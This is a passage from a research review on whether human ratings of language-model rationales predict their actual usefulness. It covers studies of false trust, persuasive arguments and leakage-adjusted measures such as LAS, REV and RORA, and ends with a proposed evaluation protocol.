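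In this respect the ratings matched human utility, but they predicted it much less well for individual rationales. Raters marked each StrategyQA rationale for eight properties, including grammar, factual accuracy, conciseness and new information. In the researchers' statistical model, the predicted chance of a correct answer was about 37 percent with a concise rationale and 33 percent with a wordy one. It was about 33 percent when the rationale added new information and 37 percent when it did not. Among pairs of properties, good grammar combined with giving away the answer had the largest positive effect, but the margin of error was more than twice the size of the effect.

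Combining the properties worked somewhat better. The predicted chance rose above one half when a rationale had six of the eight properties. It could lack coherence, which here means containing nothing irrelevant, and support for the model's answer, which doesn't help a reader when that answer is wrong.

### Training on predicted utility

The same researchers then tried to train T5-Large to write more useful rationales. They needed an automatic substitute for human readers, and they had noticed that useful rationales also helped people with related questions. For example, a rationale that gives the areas of the Moscow Kremlin (68 acres) and Disneyland (85 acres) lets a reader work out both whether the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland and whether it is larger. On new questions that needed similar reasoning, people were right 45.7 percent of the time after reading a useful rationale and 38.5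 percent after one that was not useful.

Their score, GEN-U, replaces the people with two small T5 models that answer the related questions, one with the rationale and one without. For each related question, the rationale gets:

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it} \\ 0 & \text{if both answers are right} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer with the rationale is wrong} \end{cases}$$

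The rationale's overall score is the most common value. It predicted human utility better than the model's accuracy did, with a $U$ of 0.227.

After training with GEN-U as the reward, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.1 to 17.0 percent, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1 to 40.2 percent. T5-Large's own accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.1 percent. On a test set of 458 questions, these changes amount to nine more useful rationales, 18 fewer that were not useful, and nine fewer correct answers. Changes this small could be due to chance. The direction is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that training for human utility works or that it lowers accuracy.

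### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

A person judging a model's answer can mistakenly accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured both mistakes in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Four of the eight answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but could seldom solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

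There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When half of all answers are wrong, it equals

$$\frac{w}{r + w}$$

where $r$ is the acceptance rate for right answers and $w$ is the rate for wrong ones.

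| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgements correct (%) | False trust (%) | Rated helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 | 83.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 72.4 |

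Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures for traces don't support this. People who saw a trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They judged answers correctly as often as the group with two-sided explanations.

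Compared with seeing the answer alone, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones when they saw either the two-sided explanations or the summaries, although the researchers describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition that did both. The one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points, but they were the only condition that also raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points.

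False trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer, which suggests that every kind of explanation reduced it somewhat. Palod and colleagues attribute the result to these participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had no more expertise.

The study is also too small to support the opposite conclusion with much confidence. Each group made 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point difference in accuracy between traces and the answer alone has a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error would be larger if it accounted for each person making eight of the judgements. The results don't establish whether traces or two-sided explanations work better, and are only weak evidence that either works better than showing the answer alone.

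Ratings were a poor guide to which explanations improved judgement. Participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated traces lowest and one-sided explanations highest, although only the traces came from R1's work on the problem. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly. People gave these ratings after making their decisions, so accepting an answer may have led them to call its trace helpful.

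### Longer explanations and confidence

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a model's answer was right. The questions covered exam subjects and trivia, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained information about the answers' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

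In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version was a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with the single sentence. But their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, which the researchers' analysis treats as moderate evidence of no effect on AUC.

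Both scores are low partly because of the study's design. The explanations sounded sure or unsure regardless of how confident the model was, so their wording often gave people a false cue. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't become more accurate, though, probably because recognizing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them find a better one.

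### Arguments about everyday questions

Those participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used common-sense questions, which people can answer without help. They took 50 questions each from CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, and selected the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each of these answers.

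People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. The table shows the average rating of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

| Arguments shown | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
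| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap. Arguments for wrong answers raised their plausibility ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a point. Even arguments for right answers lowered their ratings, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is plausible, readers infer that it is no more than plausible. Alternatively, the raters in the earlier study may have given higher scores to obvious answers.

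Two-sided arguments therefore look less promising here than in the exam study, perhaps because of the type of question. In mathematics, an argument against a wrong answer can point to an actual error, while an argument against a right one may only list possible mistakes. On everyday questions, a model can usually imagine circumstances that make any answer look doubtful. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued against the right answer, "bedroom", by saying that many people share one.

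### Finding an error in the reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logical problems. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then inserted one error into some of the traces. Fifty students from one of the researchers' courses each saw one problem in all six formats, with errors in some of them, and said which step, if any, was wrong.

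| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall (%) | Flawed traces flagged | Correct step identified | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22 | 91.7% (22 of 24) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) |
| Plan, then solution | 26 | 95.8% (23 of 24) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) |
| Series of subproblems | 22 | 92.3% (24 of 26) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) |
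| Filled-in template | 14 | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) |
| Majority of several traces | 0 | 93.5% (43 of 46) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) |
| Direct answer | 6 | 96.2% (25 of 26) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) |

The remaining 10 percent of participants saw no difference. The figures for identifying the correct step leave out people who flagged a trace but couldn't say which step was wrong.

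Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but detect and locate errors better in plain traces. Their data don't support the claim about detection, because people flagged 92 to 96 percent of the flawed traces in every format, and the rate was lowest for plain traces. Detection may have been easy because everyone saw the same problem six times, so a flawed version could stand out against a sound one.

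The difference in locating errors is more convincing. Participants named the correct step in 21 of 22 plain traces but only 12 of 21 plans, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Subproblems did nearly as well as plain traces, at 19 of 21. They led to more false alarms, but the difference is only three traces.

The evidence about preference is also thin. Thirteen people chose plans as the most helpful format overall, and 11 chose plain traces. On more specific questions, participants rated plain traces easiest to understand and most often chose them as the easiest format for detecting errors, but more of them chose subproblems for locating errors. The format that best supported checking was rated easiest to understand but did not win the overall preference vote.

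### Preference, human utility and benefit to a model

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured preference, human utility and benefit to a model on the same set of plans, which are step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. The models that wrote the plans were told not to reveal the answer to any step, which largely removes the problem of label leakage.

Each of 150 mathematics questions and 150 trivia questions had two plans for answering it. People picked the plan they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with a calculator or web search. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and worked through 4,388 plans. GPT-4o also followed each plan with similar tools. For both people and GPT-4o, the researchers combined accuracy and speed into one measure of how much a plan helped, adjusted for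 individual skill.

The table shows how often two of these measures favoured the same plan. Chance would give 50 percent.

| Measures compared | Mathematics (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| What people preferred and what helped people | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| What people preferred and what helped GPT-4o | 55.3 | 49.0 |
| What helped people and what helped GPT-4o | 57.3 | 62.7 |

Each column covers 150 questions, so these figures have a standard error of about 4 points, and only the last one is clearly better than chance. The measures of help are also noisy, because only about seven people followed each plan. Even a perfect judge would have disagreed with these measures fairly often, so the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger than those in the table.

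A further comparison avoids much of this problem. The researchers assigned the plans at random, so they could compare people who got the plan they had chosen with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. People therefore failed to pick the better plan even for themselves, which rules out the explanation that everyone simply has different needs.

Preference, human utility and benefit to a model are three different quantities, and a high score on one is weak evidence about the others. In one example, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given the player's total points over 15 games. They could follow one plan and subtract the points that didn't come from three-pointers across all 15 games, then divide, or follow another and divide first, then work with a single game. Most people preferred to divide last,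 which Balepur and colleagues attributed to familiarity. Only 30 percent of those who followed that plan got the answer on their first try, compared with everyone who followed the other plan. Both methods are valid, but dividing first keeps the numbers small, which is easy to overlook before doing the arithmetic.

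## How evaluation design hides the mismatch, and how to expose it

Balepur and colleagues measured preference and performance on the same plans, so they could show that preference barely predicted performance. Many evaluations of rationales could not reveal such a mismatch because of design choices that researchers usually make for good reasons.

### Rating only questions answered correctly

In this invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without rationales. Researchers then give it rationales in two styles, fluent (A) and plain (B).

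| Result with rationales | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right with both styles | 62 |
| Right only with A | 4 |
| Right only with B | 12 |
| Wrong with both | 22 |

The model gets 66 questions right with style A, four fewer than its baseline, and 74 with style B, four more than its baseline. The researchers then ask people which style they prefer, but show them only the 62 questions the model got right with both. Raters choose A on 45 of these, or 73 percent.

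The filter has removed all 16 questions on which the styles differ in accuracy. Both styles score 100 percent on the remaining 62, so raters' votes there cannot correlate with accuracy. The preference for A may be a sound judgement of those 62 pairs, but nobody knows how raters would have voted on the 12 questions where the model was right only with B. They might have chosen B every time, which would make ratings a good guide to accuracy when the styles differ, or they might have kept choosing A.

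Zelikman and colleagues used such a filter when they had people rank STaR's rationales on 50 questions that both of their models had answered correctly. There is a sensible reason for the filter, since raters who notice a wrong answer will probably mark the rationale down for that alone, which makes the ratings a poor measure of the explanation's quality.

### Showing raters the correct answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided this filter because it "may overestimate explanation quality". They kept every question and gave both GPT-3 and the raters the gold label, because in pilot studies the researchers had found it hard to judge explanations fairly when they disagreed with the answer.

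Their solution also removes wrong answers, so every rationale supports the right one and none can lead a rater to a false conclusion.

If the model chooses its own answers, showing raters the gold label can make ratings seem to predict accuracy better than they do. Suppose the question asks what a punctured basketball is not. Raters who know the answer is "full of air" will reject a polished argument for "round". Their ratings will follow the model's accuracy closely because they only have to compare its answer with the correct one. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that people can recognize a misleading rationale, when a user who didn't know the answer might have believed the argument.

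### Weak competitors and missing baselines

Poor human rationales can make ratings and accuracy appear to agree. The invented example could include a third, garbled style, C, which raters like least and with which the model gets only 50 questions right. Raters then rank the styles A, B, C, and their order by accuracy is B, A, C. Adding C raises the rank correlation from −1 to 0.5, although nothing about A or B has changed.

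CoS-E is the usual source of such weak rationales. In the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, GPT-3's explanations led the human ones by 72 points on CoS-E but by only 1 point on ECQA. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with REV, their automatic measure of new information. On CoS-E, model-written rationales for the gold label scored 0.41 and human ones scored 0.24, but on ECQA the two were almost equal (0.78 and 0.79).

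Researchers use these datasets because the explanations already exist. Researchers can also use them to answer a legitimate question, since Wiegreffe and colleagues regard the datasets as a reasonable upper limit on the quality of explanations a model trained on them could write.

Leaving out the no-rationale baseline also hides whether each style of rationale helps or harms performance. Without the figure of 70, the invented example shows only that the model does better with B than with A. Both styles would help if the baseline were 60, and both would do harm if it were 80. Bhambri and colleagues had no baseline of this kind when they compared four kinds of reasoning trace. A baseline often requires training another model, and researchers who only want to choose between kinds of trace don't need one.

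### Testing with gold rationales

A downstream model that does well with human-written rationales may do badly with the generated ones it will receive in use, as BERT did on ECQA in Kunz and colleagues' experiment.

Testing on gold rationales can reverse a comparison. Kunz and colleagues trained BERT only on generated explanations. When they tested each version on the kind of explanation it was trained on, the lower-rated multi-task explanations gave better results than the single-task ones. On human explanations, the version trained on single-task explanations did better, at 52.2 percent versus 47.9 percent.

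A test that used only human explanations would therefore have made ratings and accuracy appear to agree. Such a test is still useful because it shows how much a model could gain from good rationales and separates the reader's weaknesses from the writer's.

### Combining different qualities in one score

Kunz and colleagues asked raters five separate questions. On ECQA, the share of "yes" verdicts across the five questions averages 38.8 percent for the single-task explanations and 31.6 percent for the multi-task ones. Reporting only that average would hide that the multi-task explanations more often contained new information, which Kunz and colleagues suspect helped the classifier.

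Many studies use a combined score. Wiegreffe and colleagues complain that most earlier work merged three judgements into one rating of "informativeness": whether the information is new, whether it is relevant and whether there is enough of it. Chen and colleagues gave a rationale −1 if it failed to justify the answer, and otherwise 0 to 3 for the amount of information it added. On this scale, a set of rationales that all add a little information (1) has the same average as a set in which half add plenty (3) and half don't justify the answer (−1), although a model would probably perform quite differently with the two sets.

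A single number makes it possible to rank systems or train a reward model, and it saves raters time, but researchers can still keep the separate results. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), participants rated each explanation's usefulness and consistency and judged whether the answer was correct, while the researchers recorded how long each question took. Participants then rated usability and mental effort in a questionnaire at the end.

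Some researchers define quality as benefit. Yao, Sen and colleagues, in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, start from the view that an explanation's quality is how much it helps or impairs a model's performance. This definition is useful for choosing training data, but it rules out any mismatch between quality and benefit.

### Rating only the rationales that helped

Shwartz and colleagues showed raters only clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. This is a reasonable way to learn what kind of text corrects wrong answers, but every item in the sample has the same outcome, so the ratings can't be related to outcome.

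### Using models in place of raters

Zhao and Daumé, whose measure appears below, argue for using language models as evaluators because human evaluation is too expensive at scale and people tend to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They accept that models have biases too, but value the models' consistency.

A model used as a rater may share the biases that the evaluation should detect. Developers train many language models on human preferences, so a preference for fluent or confident text could pass from human raters to models. *Acorn* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings for 3,500 explanations and found that larger models' ratings maintained or increased the agreement among raters. This supports using such models to predict human ratings, but a model that agrees with people offers no independent check on whether they approve of the wrong rationales.

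In the energy study by Lukassen and colleagues, two models stood in for readers, and each judged the other's explanations as well as its own. This should offset any preference a model has for its own writing, but it can't offset a bias that both models share.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Better measures of benefit can remove some of these problems, especially label leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score known as LAS. A second model, the simulator, tries to predict the first model's answer, with and without the rationale. For question $x_i$, answer $\hat{y}_i$ and rationale $r_i$, the gain is

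$$g_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, r_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$$

where each term is 1 if the simulator predicts $\hat{y}_i$ from what follows the bar and 0 if it doesn't. The gain is therefore 1, 0 or −1.

A rationale counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the rationale alone. LAS is the average of the mean gains for the two groups:

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{not leaking}} g_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} g_i\right)$$

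Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of rationales in the two groups. Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. On those 80, the simulator gets 60 answers right without the rationales and 80 with them, a gain of 25 points. On the other 20, it gets 12 right without them and 9 with them, a loss of 15 points. The plain average over all 100 is a gain of 17 points, but LAS is 5 points because it weights the two groups equally.

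This adjustment can reverse the conclusion. One of the models that Hase and colleagues tested wrote explanations for SNLI without being told its own answer. With these explanations, the simulator predicted the model's answer 93.7 percent of the time, but the LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

Hase and colleagues also compared LAS with human ratings. Crowdworkers gave 902 ratings, from 1 to 5, to human and generated explanations from CoS-E and e-SNLI. The ratings did not match how much the explanations helped the simulator. Among leaking explanations on CommonsenseQA, for example, the average rating was 2.39 for those that misled the simulator, 2.65 for those that made no difference and 2.58 for those that helped.

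Leakage predicted the ratings better than anything else in the study. Explanations that leaked the answer had average ratings of 2.58 on CommonsenseQA and 3.21 on SNLI, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for those that didn't. The differences are small and don't prove that raters reward leakage, because good explanations often make the answer obvious. But they mean that a score designed to discount leakage is unlikely to agree closely with ratings.

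LAS has several weaknesses:

- It doesn't remove the gain from leakage. A rationale that consists only of the answer still counts as a success if the simulator would otherwise have been wrong.
- The group without leakage can be tiny. By the simulator's estimate, about 97 percent of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3 percent carry half the weight. If every rationale leaks, the score is undefined.
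- The test for leakage can't distinguish a rationale that states the answer from one that gives such a good reason that the answer is obvious.
- The simulator predicts the model's answer, which may be wrong. A high score means that the rationale reveals what the model will answer, not that it improves accuracy.

The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for a person. Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples. Their results matched the simulator's on whether the explanation leaked in 78 percent of cases. But of the 159 explanations that helped the simulator, only 50 helped the person, mostly because the person was either right without the explanation or still wrong with it. Explanations that hurt the simulator's performance often had no effect on the person's.

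### REV

Chen and colleagues designed REV to measure only what a rationale adds to an empty restatement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one evaluation model, $g'$, to predict the answer from such a restatement $b$, and another, $g$, to predict it from the restatement and the rationale together. The score for a rationale $r$ is

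$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

Invented probabilities for the basketball question show how REV differs from the simpler measure of benefit, which compares the rationale with the question alone. If the restatement alone gives "full of air" a probability of 0.8, and adding the clumsy rationale about air raises it to 0.9, REV is log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. The fluent rationale repeats the restatement, so the probability stays at 0.8 and REV is zero. If the question alone gave a probability of 0.4, the simpler measure would give the fluent rationale log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69.

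On CommonsenseQA, a restatement containing the answer doesn't bring the probability to 1 because the evaluation model receives no separate list of choices and still has to identify which words in the sentence are the answer.

Chen and colleagues had people rate rationales from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. Raters and REV ranked the sources in the same order: human explanations, rationales written for the gold label, those written after the model's own answer, and those written before it. LAS reversed the last two. But the raters were scoring how much information each rationale added, and they had been trained to recognize empty restatements. The match is evidence that REV measures new information, but not that it predicts which rationales people would choose without that criterion and training.

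REV also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to chain-of-thought rationales from GPT-3, which answered 77 percent of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and Google's LaMDA, which answered 59 percent correctly. LaMDA was less accurate, but its rationales had a slightly higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3. For both models, rationales for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones, because they also added information supporting the answer the model had chosen.

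Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy. They also point out that REV does not measure whether a rationale is true, and that its scores depend on the evaluation model and on the quality of the human rationales used to train that model.

### RORA

Jiang and colleagues found a more basic problem with REV, which works only if the restatement leaves some doubt about the answer. The restatement of a true-or-false question leaves almost none. For example, "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals that the answer is "true". They also found that a rationale that only repeats the question gets a high REV score (0.436). This is probably because the evaluation model can compare the question with the restatement and identify which words are new.

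Their alternative, RORA, tries to make the evaluation model ignore the words that give the answer away. It has three steps:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. Because it is too simple to reason, the words it relies on are likely to be the leaks.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and leaves the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged.
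3. The evaluation model trains on all the versions, always with the true answer as its target. A penalty pushes it towards a single way of predicting that works equally well on every version, so it can't depend on the rewritten words.

The score is this evaluation model's average improvement over a model that has only the question. In the fluent basketball rationale, "full of air" might become "round" in one version and "gone" in another, so those words would no longer help. The clumsy rationale is harder to handle because "air" is part of both the answer and the reason.

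Jiang and colleagues tested the three measures on human explanations and on rationales they deliberately made empty. The LAS figures are in percentage points.

| Rationale | LAS, ECQA | REV, ECQA | RORA, ECQA | LAS, StrategyQA | REV, StrategyQA | RORA, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 36.5 | 0.284 | 1.30 | 2.4 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human explanation plus "The answer is …" | 37.3 | 0.271 | 1.33 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
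| Restated question and answer | 42.5 | 0.013 | 0.325 | 13.1 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Only "The answer is …" | 50.6 | −0.010 | 0.025 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

On ECQA, LAS scores the rationale that contains only the answer highest. REV works well on ECQA, but on StrategyQA, where answers are true or false, it scores the bare answer above the human explanation. RORA scores the human explanations well above the empty rationales on both datasets, and adding the answer to them hardly changes its scores.

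Three raters then scored each rationale from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 for 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the raters, but this is weak support for the method because a version without any of the three steps produced the same order. The correlation with ratings of individual rationales is more informative. It was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV, though REV's figure comes from a dataset that suits it badly. Even a correlation of 0.36 means that RORA scores account for only about 13 percent of the variation in ratings.

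The raters again scored new information, under instructions not to judge the explanation against their knowledge of the world. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. A generated rationale gave the wall's length as 1,948 kilometres. That figure is wrong and too short to cover the distance, so it undermines the answer "true". Raters who followed the instructions had no reason to object to the figure itself. RORA can't check facts either, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement between RORA and the raters doesn't show that a rationale is sound.

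### Prediction-explanation consistency

In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) measure whether an explanation supports the model's answer more than the opposite answer. Raters who see an explanation with only one answer can easily miss that it supports the opposite answer at least as well. For example, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's positive language once to explain why the review was genuine and again to explain why it was fake.

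For a question $q$, an answer $a$, its opposite $\neg a$ and an explanation $e$, the score is

$$C = \log\frac{p(a \mid q, e)}{p(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{p(a \mid q)}{p(\neg a \mid q)}$$

where $p$ is the model's own probability. Suppose the model gives "genuine" a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises this to 0.9, or 9 to 1, the score is log(9/4), or about 0.81. If the explanation lowers it to 0.6, the score is about −0.98, even though the model still considers the review genuine.

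Zhao and Daumé applied the measure to explanations of whether hotel and product reviews were genuine. The share of explanations with negative scores was 62 percent for Yi-1.5, 75 percent for Llama 2 and 86 percent for Mistral. These figures may exaggerate the problem because the researchers had trained the models to classify reviews without any explanation in the prompt, so unfamiliar text might lower a model's confidence whatever it contained. Comparing each explanation with an irrelevant text of the same length would test this. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, and in many cases scores from different wordings were only moderately correlated.

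The researchers then trained the models to write explanations with higher scores. To test the result, they trained "student" models on 10 or 20 examples of a model's answers and explanations, and checked how well the students predicted its other answers. On hotel reviews, a Llama 2 student had an F1 score of 59.6 with answers alone, 58.3 with ordinary explanations and 63.4 with the more consistent ones. The improvement over ordinary explanations held for all three models on both datasets.

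As with LAS, the students were predicting a model's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Zhao and Daumé collected no human ratings, so we don't know whether people prefer the more consistent explanations.

### A minimal protocol

None of these measures replaces a direct comparison of ratings with task performance. A study that could detect a mismatch needs at least the following:

1. Raters and the downstream model receive the same rationales, written by the model that will write them in use.
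2. The researchers choose the questions before they know which ones the model gets right, and keep the wrong answers.
3. Raters are split at random into two arms. Those in one arm know the correct answer. Those in the other see the question, the choices and the answer that the rationale supports, but not whether it is right.
4. The downstream model also answers every question without a rationale, and with an empty text as long as the rationale.
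5. The researchers estimate the association between ratings and correct answers for individual rationales, with a margin of error.
6. They report how many wrong answers the rationales fixed and how many right answers they broke.

Comparing raters who know the answer with raters who don't would show how much knowing it affects their approval of a rationale. Rating without the answer is closer to ordinary use.

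The empty text separates the effect of a rationale's content from the effect of adding any text, as the mismatched explanations did in the energy study. The choice of filler could make a rationale look useful or useless, so it is safer to use several fillers and report the range. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model's accuracy was 95 percent with a full chain of reasoning, but 61, 70 or 75 percent when researchers replaced the answer in the chain with one of three fillers.

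For the association, a simple comparison of average ratings is misleading, because easy questions may produce both good rationales and right answers. With at least two rationales per question, researchers can account for difficulty by fitting

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{rating}_{ij} + u_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the downstream model answers question $j$ correctly with rationale $i$, and $u_j$ allows for how hard the question is. If $\beta_1$ is positive, better-rated rationales go with more right answers to equally difficult questions. Lukassen and colleagues included a similar term for each forecast in their analysis.

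*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a simpler analysis of this kind. People rated explanations of a model's predictions, then predicted how the model would respond to a changed input. Ratings did not predict who got this right, even after the researchers adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. The researchers add that they "have not shown that there is no association".

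To claim from a small study that there is no association, researchers should first decide which values of $\beta_1$ are too small to matter, and then show that the true value almost certainly lies among them. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on accuracy this way. In one comparison, only 35 percent of the probability fell within the range they had defined as negligible, well below the 95 percent they required.

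The invented example is also too small to rule out chance. On 12 questions the model was right only with style B, and on 4 it was right only with style A. If the styles were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. With 500 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 20, which is very unlikely to be chance.

Ratings on that scale are affordable. Two rationales for each of 500 questions, with three raters in each arm, require 6,000 verdicts. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $0.20 for five yes/no verdicts, so 6,000 would cost about $240 before fees at that rate. But their raters spent only seven or eight seconds on each verdict, hardly enough time to check an argument. Allowing three minutes per verdict, at the same target wage of $15 an hour, would raise the cost to $4,500.

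Counting fixed and broken answers separately shows what a net change in accuracy conceals. The invented totals are compatible with these counts:

| Style | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| B | 9 | 5 | +4 |

Some answers change whenever the prompt changes. If an empty text also made five right answers wrong, adding any text might explain the five that B made wrong, but A would have made twice as many wrong.

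The counts also make the ratings easier to interpret. Suppose raters who don't know the answers accept A's rationale on five of the six questions it fixed and eight of the ten it broke. They accept B's on six of the nine it fixed and one of the five it broke. The raters accept A's rationales more often, but they accept the helpful and harmful ones at nearly the same rate. Their ratings of B's rationales are a much better guide to when the model should use them.
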